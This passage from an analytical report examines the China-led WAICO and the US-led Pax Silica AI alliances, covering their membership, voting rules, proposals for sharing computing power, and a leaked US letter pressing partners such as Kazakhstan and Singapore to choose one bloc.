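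In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), and WAICO held its first summit in Beijing. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reported that a Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. It is unclear whether the agreement itself is in force, since many signatories have yet to ratify it.

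Sytnik explained that WAICO deals only with civilian AI and is open to every state. Each member has one vote, and a two-thirds majority decides if the council cannot reach consensus. No member therefore has the veto that Russia used at the talks on autonomous weapons. China still has considerable influence because it hosts the headquarters and acts as depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The agreement sets no limit on the share of the budget that one donor can provide.

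WAICO is the clearest case here of an unconcluded agreement that gained members after its sponsor publicised it, though private persuasion was probably a major reason they joined. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cited a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese officials had lobbied Southeast Asian governments heavily before the signing and offered them "exclusive privileges". Of those governments, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar became founders. The year of publicity made the proposal familiar, but governments signed only after China had produced a text and set a date.

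China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal cannot have been a response to Pax Silica. CGTN reported that China was speeding up WAICO's creation about a week before Pax Silica's second summit, so the new members announced there did not prompt that effort. Competition may have made both sponsors work harder, but neither group began in response to the other's recruitment.

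### Plans to share computing power

A guaranteed supply of computing power would be a much stronger club benefit than an invitation to investment meetings, but neither group is known to offer such a supply. At the Beijing summit, Iran, which had joined WAICO in August, called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China would struggle to supply that computing power because American export controls limit its own access to advanced chips.

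China can more easily offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xi promoted them when he launched WAICO, but countries can use them without joining. Reuters has reported that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it imposed them and exempted WAICO's members, access to those models could become a benefit of membership.

Wider proposals for sharing computing power have attracted support mainly because they require very little. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, among other things. In the digital compact they adopted that month, governments only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing, and did not set up the fund. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed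 a declaration that referred to a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to provide chips. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which suggests that neither saw it as a claim on its own computing power.

India joined Pax Silica during the same summit at which it hosted a declaration on access for everyone. Pax Silica was more selective, but it could offer investment in chips and minerals that the declaration did not promise.

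The closest working example of shared computing is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together and give researchers and companies access to them. It rests on EU law and a common budget, and a loose group of governments could not easily reproduce either.

### Asking partners to choose

China had responded to the chip pacts by warning undecided governments and imposing controls on minerals. When WAICO began to compete for members, the United States also prepared to put pressure on governments. On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI statement in June. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. An American official told Reuters that partners could not "have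 it both ways".

The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later it had still not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The leak may therefore have delivered the warning without committing Washington to act on it. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reported that China's embassy said such actions would hold back AI and serve nobody's interests.

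Kazakhstan was the obvious target for expulsion. It had joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later, and in October it was still the only country in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026). Expelling it would be awkward for the United States, because Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. It could keep selling uranium after an expulsion, but the planned minerals zone would be harder to justify. Other governments may therefore doubt that the United States would carry out the threat.

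The leak may have had more influence on governments that had not yet chosen. WAICO's membership rose from 29 to 38 in the four weeks before Reuters published the letter, and was still 38 in reports from November. A successful warning would produce this pattern. However, many countries outside both groups had no Pax Silica membership to lose, and growth would probably have slowed anyway because states that wanted to be founders had reason to sign quickly.

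Singapore had more at stake because it was a founder of Pax Silica and had also been invited to join WAICO. On 9 September, almost four weeks after the leak, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the government was still considering the invitation and would judge each initiative by how it served Singapore's interests. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but the text does not prevent it from also joining WAICO.
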